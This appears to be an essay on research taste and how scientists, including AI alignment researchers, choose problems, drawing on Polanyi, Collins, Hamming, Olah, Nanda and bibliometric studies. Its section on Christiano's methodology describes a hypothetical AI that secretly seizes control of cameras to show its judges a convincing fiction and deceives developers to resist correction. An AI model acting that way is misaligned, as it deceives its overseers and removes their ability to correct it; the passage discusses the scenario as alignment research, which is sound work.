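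Polanyi knew that perception can go wrong. In a demonstration by Ames, a viewer looks into a room that is secretly lopsided and sees a small boy as taller than a grown man. The viewer has seen so many rectangular rooms that he can't help seeing this one as rectangular, and Polanyi reported that people who have seen fewer such rooms are less easily fooled. The illusion usually persists even when the viewer knows about it, although it can break down if he taps the walls with a stick. An alignment researcher whose judgment was formed on today's models could misjudge a new kind of model in the same way. In a footnote, Polanyi set aside why tacit judgments tend to be right and said he was concerned only with their structure and range.

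Polanyi also supplied his critics with an example. The Azande of central Africa consulted an oracle by giving poison to a fowl and seeing whether it died. "The Stability of Beliefs" describes how they explained each awkward result using their other beliefs, so that no single failure counted against the oracle. Polanyi thought scientists protect their theories in a similar way, for example, by calling a contrary result an anomaly. He believed science was more often right, but he had no general rule that proved it.

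Popper heard the paper and later wrote to Polanyi, accepting that such excuses are always available but saying that "faith in reason" requires people not to use them. Researchers who share a taste face the same danger. When a project they liked fails, they can say that the student was weak or that the idea was ahead of its time. Polanyi relied on scientists to correct one another, an idea he developed into a politics of science in "The Republic of Science". But colleagues with the same taste may accept the same excuses.

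However, the researcher could meet Popper's demand without listing her clues. She could say what result would make her drop the backtracking project even if she had no idea why she liked it.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in the laboratory by following the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them. He later visited five laboratories in North America. He chose the case partly because the laser either worked or didn't, which made success easy to recognise.

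Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory that had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff moving between them. Even then, first attempts often failed. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to operate, and gave up.

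Much of what the papers left out was nevertheless easy to put into words. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would keep the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame.

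Sometimes the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

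Other details stayed out of print because scientists were competing. Some answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, and one said to Collins that he had always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". Many early articles were mainly claims to have got there first. So Collins didn't claim that nobody could ever build the laser from a paper. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors, and Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

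The study is about building a device, but it includes two judgments about whether the problem was worth pursuing. The inventors went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle couldn't possibly work. A journal rejected their first article because the referee didn't find it particularly interesting. The inventors' judgment was better than the arguments against them, and the referee's was poor. A single success can't show how often either kind of judgment is right.

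### Which kind is problem choice?

Collins went on to sort tacit knowledge into kinds. Collins (2001) offered a classification meant to bring out what the idea implies for scientific practice, and his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is merely unstated. People could put it into words, but they keep it secret, or don't realise that others need it.
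- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is hard to state in a form that anyone can use, because it depends on the body and brain. Riding a bicycle is the usual example.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it by taking part. Collins thinks that nobody knows how to make it fully explicit.

Collins's 1974 paper has a good example of the collective kind. People who know algebra can tell whether two uses of the letter *x* mean the same thing. If someone tried to write down all the rules for this, the list would resemble a list of every use of *x* so far, and a student couldn't learn from it how to use *x* in a new case.

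The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are disputable. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that for Collins, the craft knowledge that moves between laboratories only when people do is collective. But at least some of what the laser builders lacked was relational, because someone who had noticed the long wire could warn others about it in a sentence.

Choosing a problem seems to involve all three. The backtracking researcher may have seen the same pattern in two other models and not thought to mention it, in which case a colleague could find out by asking. She may also be responding to some feature of the plots that she hasn't noticed, as the laser builders responded to a layout whose importance they didn't understand. Her colleague might find it by altering the plots one feature at a time and asking which versions still excite her. If her reaction depends on many slight features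 at once, a written description may help a beginner no more than the cyclist's formula would, but she could still show the beginner examples.

Her sense of what her field would find new and important is the part she is least likely to be able to put into words. She picked it up from years of talks, papers and arguments, and it changes as other people publish. A list of good problems she wrote in January could be out of date by June, and rules for writing such lists would have the trouble Collins found with *x*.

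Neither Polanyi nor Collins shows how much of taste cannot be stated. Much of what researchers call taste could be relational, in which case a patient colleague could help them put much of it into words. So when a researcher says she can't explain her choice, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone has tried to help her explain it.

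## What do researchers say about their taste, and can it be taught?

Several successful researchers have tried to describe their own taste, usually for younger colleagues. The best-known attempt is *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who founded the theory of error-correcting codes. He gave the talk many times before turning it into the closing chapter of a book.

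### Hamming's rules

Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs. He asked them what the important problems in chemistry were, then which of them they were working on, and finally why they were working on anything else. After that he was no longer welcome at the table. Months later, one of the chemists told him that he had thought about the question all summer and that it had been well worth the effort. The chemist soon became head of his group, and Hamming never heard of the others again. Hamming told the story to persuade people to work on important problems, but it is odd evidence for that advice, because the chemist said he hadn't changed his research.

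Hamming thought a problem's importance depended partly on whether there was a possible way to attack it, not just on the consequences of solving it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but few physicists work on them because nobody has much idea how to start. Hamming said most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems they don't yet know how to solve. When a clue to one of them turns up, they drop other work and pursue it. He also kept Friday afternoons for large questions, such as how computers would change science, so he could steer his daily work in a useful direction.

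A researcher can follow these rules without having much taste. She can write down ten problems and cross out those that nobody knows how to approach. But the interpretability researcher has a way to start on both the testing project and the backtracking project, so she can't use the rules to choose between them.

Hamming qualified the rules himself. He thought famous scientists often do worse work later because they will only work on important problems, and so stop planting the "little acorns" that might grow. By his reasoning, scientists should also work on small problems that seem capable of growing, but he didn't explain how to recognise them.

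Hamming was also brief about one of his own best judgments. His colleague Bill Pfann asked him for help with zone melting, a way of purifying materials. Pfann's department thought little of him or his idea, but Hamming thought the idea was great and gave him all the computer time he needed. Zone melting turned out to be what Bell Labs needed to make transistors. Hamming explained why he didn't hold Pfann's inarticulateness against him, but he did not say what made the idea look great.

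In *Learning to Learn*, the opening lecture of a course for graduate students, Hamming (1995) said he wanted to teach "style", by which he meant working on the right problem at the right time and in the right way. He said that style can't be put into words, so he could only give examples and let the students infer it. He compared himself to a running coach, who can comment on how somebody runs but can't run the mile for him. Moros's summary of *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, the book that grew out of the course, quotes a passage in which Hamming says he took his method from art teachers, who let an advanced student paint and then suggest what they would have done differently.

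Hamming was consistent in giving rules while denying that they were enough. Under his rules, a scientist asks whether a problem is important and whether there is a way to attack it, but she needs style to answer well. His claim that nobody could put style into words is harder to accept. He supported it mainly by comparing style to art and religious experience, which doesn't show that he couldn't explain what he saw in zone melting.

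### Why taste is slow to learn

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, gives a more practical explanation of why taste is hard to develop. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns how good her choices were only a few times a year. If each project takes four months, she will see the results of 30 projects in ten years, whereas a mentor could rate 30 ideas in an afternoon.

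Most of Olah's exercises therefore trade accuracy for quantity. Besides asking a mentor for ratings from 1 to 10, he suggests watching for people who try an idea you have had and comparing their results with what you expected. Someone who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she pursues, so other people will test some of them. He also recommends interviewing colleagues about how they pick problems. He thinks these exercises have helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but he calls the post a rough note and himself hardly an expert.

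In a 2025 post on research taste, Neel Nanda also blames slow feedback. He thinks taste is not mystical or innate and that people mostly learn it, though talent matters. He uses "taste" more broadly than Olah does, to cover decisions throughout a project, such as which odd result to follow up and which experiment would separate two explanations.

Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that a lead is promising or a waste of time, and it is why the researcher is excited about her backtracking plots. A conceptual framework is a working knowledge of the field's methods and findings, which would help her judge whether the pattern is a by-product of how she made the plots. The strategic picture covers what matters in the field and what others have tried, and she could use it to see whether anyone needs an explanation of backtracking. Conviction is the confidence that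 would keep her going after three failed experiments.

Intuition is the hardest part of research taste to explain to anyone else. Nanda thinks people can learn the framework and the strategic picture much more easily, from papers and conversations, and that a good framework can explain a gut feeling or overrule it. If he is right, a researcher who can't explain her excitement about a problem can still tell a funder what she knows about the method and why the field needs the result, and "it's a matter of taste" would be a poor reason not to.

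Nanda warns that people generally acquire conviction long before their intuitions are any good. He has often mentored people who were too attached to flawed ideas, and he finds it helps them a lot to see some of their exciting ideas fail. According to *Random Notes from R. W. Hamming, Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming thought it more efficient to study successes than failures, because there are so many ways of being wrong and so few of being right. But a student who studies only successes can't find out how often people felt just as sure and were wrong.

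### Two methods that seem to need less taste

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) sets out an unusually explicit procedure. Christiano wants a way to train AI systems that would not lead them to deceive their developers and resist correction, even in the worst plausible case. He proposes a training method, looks for a plausible story in which it fails, and if he finds one, looks for a better method.

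Christiano considers training an AI by having people judge its plans from videos that predict what the world's cameras would show if it carried them out. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the judges do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show people a convincing fiction, which looks better to them than any real future. He doesn't know whether this would happen, but he rejects the training method because he can't find a contradiction in the story.

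He tests the stories by filling in details. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He noticed that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then found a version of the story without that flaw and went back to improving the training method.

A critic can follow this work step by step and attack any story. But Christiano still has to judge whether a story is plausible, and he relied on intuition more openly when he chose the problem. He guessed that the chance of finding a method for which he could tell no plausible failure story was 25–50%, and he said the 50% came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He could describe some of them, such as his view that researchers surprisingly often either solve theoretical problems or learn clearly why they can't be solved. He also felt strongly that people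 ought to be able to avoid serious misalignment if they knew what they were doing. He thought it would be crazy to be confident on these grounds, but he considered them good enough for a gamble.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, described a much looser approach in a 2024 interview. He sometimes starts from a problem he wants to solve, and at other times he notices that something seems to work and pursues it. He may work out the theory of change only during the project. He once thought of a question that might reveal whether a model knew it was being tested, and he tried it on some models without having ranked the problem among the field's priorities. The result was interesting. After a day or so of such experiments, he writes up what he found and why it might matter, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue.

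Perez said he didn't think he had particularly strong intuitions about alignment. He needs them less because his experiments are quick, so a bad choice may waste only a few hours. Working this way also makes Olah's problem of waiting months for a result much smaller. But a day of experiments can show that an idea works without showing that it is worth pursuing. To judge that, Perez relies partly on what other people in the field consider important.

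A commenter on the interview objected that choosing whatever is quick and easy, and listening to what others talk about, would lead to mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez guessed that they disagreed partly over whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. If good ideas are already available, a researcher can do a lot of good by taking one and working fast. If they are scarce, she has to find one that her colleagues aren't yet discussing, and their reactions will help her less.

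### Where advice runs out

Other researchers replied to Olah with suggestions. Rachel Prudden proposed imagining that another group has already published your planned paper and asking whether you are excited to read it. Preetum Nakkiran recommended writing a few pages before committing more than a month to a project, explaining why the question is interesting, what good an answer would do and which result seems likely. He offered this as a way to think better and get comments, so a researcher might want to write down her reasons even if no funder asked for them.

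Some of the advice conflicts. Hamming admired scientists who drop everything when a clue appears, but Andy Matuschak warned against rushing into an idea as soon as it seems feasible, because he often finds a deeper version if he waits. Hamming asked people why they weren't working on the most important problems in their field, while Matuschak suggested asking the same about the most interesting ones. Olah hopes researchers will come to find the important problems exciting, but until they do, he advises them not to force themselves to work on something that bores them.

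Each of these suggestions is probably right for some people some of the time, but none includes a rule for telling when. A scientist who has just found a clue needs taste to decide whether to follow Hamming or Matuschak.

Warnings are easier to apply, because a colleague can often see the mistake. Olah's examples include researchers who stay with a topic they began by accident, and beginners who wait for a perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. He tells the first group to set aside a week or two every year or two, list the most promising alternatives and ask what they would choose if starting again. He advises the beginners to help with somebody else's project. A student can follow both remedies without already having good judgment, though neither guarantees a good choice.

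### Learning from a mentor

Apprenticeship is the traditional way to learn what written advice leaves out. A student works beside an experienced researcher, watches her make choices and hears what she thinks of his. In his *Foreword* (2018) to Hamming's book, Bret Victor asks where else a serious student of scientific creativity could watch a master at work. Perez thinks junior researchers who start from whatever seems to work will do less well unless a mentor helps them with overall direction.

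Nanda recommends that students predict a mentor's answer before asking for it. Suppose the interpretability researcher shows her mentor the backtracking plots, expecting him to rate the project an 8, and he gives it a 4. When she asks why, he says he once saw a similar pattern in a model that had merely learned to start a new paragraph after certain words. She repeats his reasoning in her own words and asks what she has missed, which Nanda considers one of the best ways to learn from people. She now has a check to run on her plots that her mentor might never have thought to write down.

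The mentor may not be able to explain why he gave a 4, but the student can still remember it. After fifty such surprises, she may predict his ratings well even if neither can say how she does it. Nanda compares this to training a neural network on labelled examples. Learning only from one's own projects is more like slow trial and error. Nanda expects students to get better at designing experiments much sooner than at choosing projects, because experiments often give results within days.

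A mentor can correct a student's choices without a theory of his own, so the complaint that nobody can teach taste unless they can state it is too strong. But he can do this for only a few students at a time.

### Laureates who trained laureates

The best-known evidence for apprenticeship comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite* (1977). She collected biographical data on Nobel laureates who had done their prize-winning research in the United States, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living there. Many of the laureates had trained under earlier laureates, as one would expect if great scientists pass on their taste.

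But as Zuckerman described, laureates can choose among many applicants, and the most promising students try hard to join the best laboratories. A student good enough to win a Nobel Prize might have won it under somebody else, in which case the laureate recognised talent and may have added little to it.

A famous laboratory also gives the student equipment and introductions. Zuckerman found that future laureates accumulated advantages that widened the gap between them and other scientists in both performance and rewards. A researcher could test for selection by comparing students whom laureates narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be about equally talented. If the accepted students did better, she still would not know whether they had learned better taste or just used better equipment.

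*Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports a more recent figure from an analysis by *Nature*, in which 702 of 736 laureates belong to a single academic family, connected by links between mentors and the people they mentored. But two laureates can be connected through a shared mentor even if neither taught the other, and a chain of such links can join people who never met. Scientists who won nothing also have mentors, and many might belong to the same family. Without a count of them, we can't tell from this figure whether training under a laureate helps.

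### Whose taste does the student learn?

A mentor might also teach a student his preferences along with his judgment, or instead of it. His rating of an idea depends partly on how good the idea is, partly on what he happens to like, and partly on chance, such as his mood that day. If the student averages a hundred ratings, the error due to chance shrinks to about a tenth of its size in a single rating, but the error due to his preferences doesn't shrink at all. If he always gives two extra points to ideas with elegant mathematics, she will learn to do the same. She may then predict his ratings almost perfectly without choosing problems any better than before.

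Two of the people who replied to Olah were suspicious of mentors. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to established ones, who have their own agendas, and admitted that the same argument could be used against his advice.

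Hamming thought a student should accept a master's authority only for a time. A painter who copies his teacher exactly won't become great, and by the time he has learned the style, people want a different one. Hamming's boss had made his name with one branch of mathematics and disapproved when Hamming used computing machines instead. The boss had good evidence that his method worked, but only on the problems of his youth.

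Alignment researchers may face this problem sooner, because the models they study change so quickly. Perez encourages his collaborators to experiment with each new generation of models, since each one usually opens up easy work that nobody has done. A mentor who learned what was worth trying on older models could underrate such work out of habit.

A student can protect herself somewhat by learning from people who disagree. Perez has seen researchers learn a great deal by working with someone who holds strong and controversial views, and he thinks they can understand one worldview this way and then move on to another. Some people who worked with him decided they disliked his way of doing research, and he counted this as useful too. Olah suggests working out the strongest case for a neighbouring school's taste and asking where one's own community has been wrong in the last few years. If two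 mentors from different schools rate an idea very differently, at least one of them is wrong or is reporting a preference. Agreement between them doesn't prove they are right, because they may have picked up the same habit from the field.

The student can test her mentor's judgment on ideas that other people have already tried, without relying on anyone's rating. Before reading a new paper, she can guess what he would have said about the idea and then see how it turned out. If he tends to like ideas, this test will still make his judgment look better than it is, because most failed ideas never become papers.

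## How do scientists actually choose their problems?

Hamming and Olah give advice on how scientists should choose problems. Sociologists and economists have tried to find out how scientists actually choose them, mostly by studying published papers and grant applications. This way, they don't have to rely on scientists to remember or admit why they picked a topic.

Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed the Nobel laureates, wrote about how scientists choose problems in "Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science" (1978). She and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg later studied problems that scientists had passed over. Their paper *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986) calls a discovery "postmature" if people judge afterwards that it came late. Their example is sex in bacteria, which Lederberg had helped discover. If biologists could have found it years sooner, many capable people had a good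 problem within reach and worked on something else. But one example can't show how often this happens, and a problem looks better once somebody has solved it.

### Known links and new ones

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) analyzed 6.46 million abstracts of biomedical articles, concentrating on the years 1983 to 2008. They built a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals whenever an article dealt with both. Each link in a new article could repeat a known link, join two known chemicals for the first time, or bring in a chemical new to the network. For example, a 2007 article added a new link by showing that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells against a poison called kainic acid.

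Repeats made up 85.8% of the links, about six times as many as the other two kinds together. The ratio was the same in the version published in 2015, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). The proportions hardly changed over 25 years, although the ratio of untried links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were not taking full advantage of the chance to explore.

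It is hard to know how many of those untried links were worth trying. Most pairs of chemicals probably have little to do with each other, and a biologist with excellent taste would ignore nearly all of them. Foster and colleagues allowed for this and still thought scientists explored too little, but they did not know how many good links remained. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also found that scientists connect only a small percentage of the facts available to them. It offers three possible reasons: scientists lack the resources, many combinations give negative results, or scientists lack interest, which is the only one of the three that sounds like taste.

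The method can also miss an original question about familiar chemicals, because it counts two articles about aspirin and warfarin as the same link even if one is about preventing strokes and the other is about a new dose. Novelty also isn't always what a field needs. *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues that valuing novelty too highly could slow progress, and that predictive power should carry more weight.

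Foster and colleagues then asked whether new links are worth the risk to the scientist. Articles with new links or new chemicals received more citations on average, but with more variation. The data left out projects that never led to a publication, so they calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as a safe one. Articles with only known links averaged 8.38 citations and those with a new link averaged 11.00, so a project seeking a new link would have to succeed at least 76% as often (8.38/11.00) as one that stays with known links. The last column of the table shows what this would mean if 80% of safe projects succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration.

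| Strategy | Share of links | Mean citations per article | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat known links | 85.8% | 8.38 | 80% |
| Link known chemicals for the first time | 12.4% | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduce a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues thought risky projects probably fail too often to justify the risk for a scientist who cares only about citations. If they are right, such a scientist should almost always repeat known links, but scientists take more risks than that. The failure rate is their guess, because nobody counted the failures.

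They suggested that scientists take the extra risks in the hope of an extraordinary success. In support, they found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals, and new links within a subfield, more often than other scientists. They left open whether the winners start more risky projects, have more foresight or are luckier. Curiosity would also explain the extra risk.

### Good for a career, bad for a field

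In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, the same group (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) asked how well scientists' choices serve science as a whole. They treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of this kind, and found that biomedical scientists mostly stay close to central, well-studied molecules. As UChicago Medicine describes, they also simulated thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer and compared how many experiments each needed to make the same discoveries. As a field matured, the efficient strategies became riskier and looked for more distant connections, while real scientists grew more cautious. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery.

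A field can search inefficiently even if every scientist in it judges her own prospects perfectly. Suppose ten laboratories study a famous molecule that has a 50% chance of yielding one discovery, however many laboratories study it. If all ten are equally likely to make the discovery first, each has a 5% chance. An obscure molecule offers a 3% chance to a laboratory that studies it alone, so no laboratory gains by moving. But if nine of them moved to nine different obscure molecules, the expected number of discoveries would rise from 0.5 to 0.77. So the simulations don't show that scientists have poor taste, since the way science gives out credit could produce the same result. They also measure how fast scientists uncover links, which is only a rough guide to how fast they learn anything worth knowing.

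Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments are likely to succeed. If alignment is like biomedicine in this respect, the criticism applies less to a young branch such as interpretability. The researcher could study a pattern close to those her colleagues already work on and still have a fair chance of finding something.

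Other studies are more favourable to scientists. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, followed three decades of discoveries about baker's yeast and found that important subjects tend to be studied earlier, as we would expect if biologists can tell what matters. They also found that biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how laboratories allocate their resources, estimates that the laboratories explored extensively and that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they hadn't. The study interprets this as a sign of sophisticated decisions. But a model that matches a laboratory's decisions doesn't show how the head of the laboratory made them. The head may have worked them out, followed instinct or copied a successful neighbour.

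### Antibodies, grants and deadlines

Biologists neglect some problems that other biologists consider promising. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that even highly promising genes remain unstudied even though current technology would allow the work. They think the causes may include how much people already know about a gene, whether laboratories can get the reagents, what grants support, how students train, and what junior researchers need for their careers.

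A PhD student with three years of funding has good reason to choose a gene he can buy an antibody for. He may say the problem feels tractable, and he would be right. Hamming thought a problem isn't important unless there is some way to attack it, so good taste has to take the available tools into account. But the student goes wrong if he also comes to believe that his gene matters more than a gene with no antibody.

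Grant reviewers can also push scientists away from new ideas. A commentator on the group's work told Inside Science that very little truly innovative research survives a review panel of 30 well-established scientists. AI tools may have the same effect. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and the AI tools favoured tried-and-tested fields over new ideas. That pattern alone doesn't show whether the tools drew people into established fields or people in those fields had more use for the tools.

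### The price of changing topic

The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction. If scientists chose topics mainly for money or convenience, a modest grant might be enough. Myers studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on one narrow topic. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains that he used NIH data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how similar applicants' earlier work was to each call.

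*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes a substantial amount of funding "in expectation", meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. At the one-in-five odds that ACSH gives, a $2.5 million grant is worth $500,000 to someone deciding whether to apply. The American Economic Association's summary of the study notes that money and the topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work both affected who applied, but similarity mattered much more.

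Myers gave a more precise figure in a 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The 2020 abstract omits this figure but adds that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

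Myers's result shows that scientists are reluctant to change topics, but not why. One may refuse because she thinks her present problem is better than anything the NIH wants studied. Another might love the new topic but would have to replace her equipment, spend two years reading and find new collaborators. A third may not apply because she expects reviewers to prefer people already in the field. All three would look the same in a study of who applies, but a defender of taste would say that only the first was exercising it.

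Changing field can hurt a scientist's prospects even before they have a laboratory. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studied applications to PhD programmes, which accepted 15.0% of applicants. An average-sized change of field was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 5.3%. Having a recommender in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, but on the study's main measure this could have been due to chance. The penalty might reflect prejudice against newcomers, or a correct judgment that they will find the programme harder.

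Few scientists change their research interests greatly over a career. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), Boleslaw Szymanski, senior author of the research it describes, says that the larger the change, the fewer people make that change.

### What happens to those who move

*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, examines how scientists' work fares when they leave their usual subject. The central result, as a reviewer summarises it in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), is that the further scientists move from their past focus, the less impact their research has.

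This result could be read as support for trusting taste. If people learn to recognise good problems by seeing hundreds of cases in one field, they should do worse in a field where they have seen few. A chemist's sense that a result is odd may be excellent in chemistry but nearly worthless in immunology. Scientists would then have a good reason for the reluctance to move that Myers measured. The same argument would count against trusting an eminent newcomer's taste in alignment on the strength of her achievements in another science.

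But a paper's impact depends on more than the choice of problem. The newcomer may choose an excellent problem and then make an experimental mistake that any insider would have avoided. Or she may do the work well but have few readers in the field because they have never heard of her. The reviewer raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences. They also questioned basing the analysis on journals rather than fields, and thought the study had under-explored the benefits of pivoting.

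A researcher could test scientists' judgment separately from their experimental skill and reputation by asking them to rate problems that other people are about to work on, some in the scientists' own field and some in a distant one. If their ratings predicted success much better in their own field, their skill and reputation could not explain the difference, because other people would be doing the work.

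### Taste or circumstance?

Most of these studies describe averages over many scientists. They show that past work, money and careers influence what people study. But two biologists with the same training and equipment may still choose different problems, and taste could explain some of that difference.

*LitPivot* (2026) examines meeting notes from four completed computer science projects and finds 21 occasions when published work led the researchers to change their idea. In 9 cases they moved away from existing work to make their own contribution new, and in the other 12 they moved closer to it to adopt good practice or make the study more convincing. Notes made during a project are better evidence than recollections years later, but people may not know, or may not say in a meeting, why they changed an idea. The researchers might have thought the revised idea was better, or they might have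 expected reviewers to prefer it.

The interpretability researcher's choice of the backtracking project is open to the same doubt. Suppose she already has software for making her plots, two earlier papers on similar patterns, and an office next to the only other person who studies them. Someone who knew these facts and nothing about her taste could have guessed which project she would pick. Her taste may still have influenced the choice by leading her to write the software in the first place. She is also more likely to succeed with tools she knows.

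Her colleague could find out more by making the testing project just as convenient, perhaps by offering her working code and help from someone who has run such experiments. If she switched, convenience probably mattered more to her than how regular her plots looked. If she stayed with her current project, he could largely rule out convenience, though not ambition.

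## Does repeated success show taste, or luck and hindsight?

A colleague who can't tell why a researcher picked her problems can still look at how they turned out. Hamming cited such records when people told him that great discoveries are mostly luck. He pointed out that Einstein did several first-rate things, and that Claude Shannon, Hamming's colleague at Bell Labs, did other important work besides founding information theory. Hamming thought both men had succeeded too often for luck to explain it. In his view, luck decides which discovery a good scientist makes, but not whether she makes one.

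### Ten thousand equally good researchers

Suppose 10,000 researchers have the same skill. Each chooses five problems in a career, and every problem has a 10% chance of leading to a hit. About 5,900 researchers will never have a hit, and about 3,300 will have exactly one. The chance of three or more is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or 0.856%, so about 86 researchers will have at least three hits.

Some of the 10,000 were almost certain to have such a record by luck, even though each had less than a 1% chance of one. People write biographies of the 86 who did, and a reader may feel that luck can't account for a record that unlikely, because the reader never hears about the 5,900 who chose problems in the same way and found nothing. This is survivorship bias. If the 86 each took on a sixth problem, they would get about nine new hits in total, the same as any other 86 researchers.

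Hamming picked Einstein and Shannon because of their records, so his argument has this weakness. But the argument is stronger for very rare achievements, because selection is less likely to explain why one person has several. Suppose that each of the 10,000 writes 50 papers, and that each paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a historic discovery. The expected number of researchers with three or more such discoveries is then only about 0.2. However, nobody knows what the chance was for any of Einstein's papers.

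Both calculations assume that one success doesn't make the next more likely. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) summarises research in which applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. A lucky early success can therefore help fund later ones.

More money doesn't guarantee better work, however. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant later outperformed narrow winners, among those who stayed in the NIH system. In the study, a near miss added 12.6% to the chance of disappearing from that system within ten years. If the weaker applicants left, those who stayed would look better even if they had learned nothing from the setback.

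Sometimes we can estimate how much the missing people matter. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that machine learning researchers who persisted with their earlier work after deep learning took off around 2013 had less impact than those who adapted. Some researchers had stopped publishing at the conferences and journals in the study. Assuming that they would have continued at their earlier level slightly increased the penalty for persisting, while assuming that they would have had no impact eliminated it. Readers of biographies can't check this way because they have no list of the people who failed.

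Olah had this bias in mind when he answered Christian Szegedy, who had said that his best work came from ideas that everybody dismissed. Suppose that 1,000 young researchers ignore their mentors and 5% of them succeed, while another 1,000 listen and 10% succeed. Fifty people can truthfully say that they succeeded by ignoring their mentors, even though listening was twice as likely to work. If Szegedy is right that defying conventional wisdom takes less skill but more courage than being ahead of everyone else, his successes may be better evidence of courage than of taste.

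### Knowing how the story ended

Szegedy began his remark with "In hindsight". Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), had students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. The students then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened. The sentence was false for three of those four groups.

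Students who read only the description gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory was 21.3% among students who read only the description and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

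Fischhoff acknowledged that changing one's mind isn't always a mistake, since the result of a war can teach people something about the armies. In a second experiment, he therefore asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. In a third, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

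The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11. A biographer who knows that a physicist won a Nobel Prize may likewise decide that the physicist's stubbornness was the key to success, though it would have explained a failure just as well.

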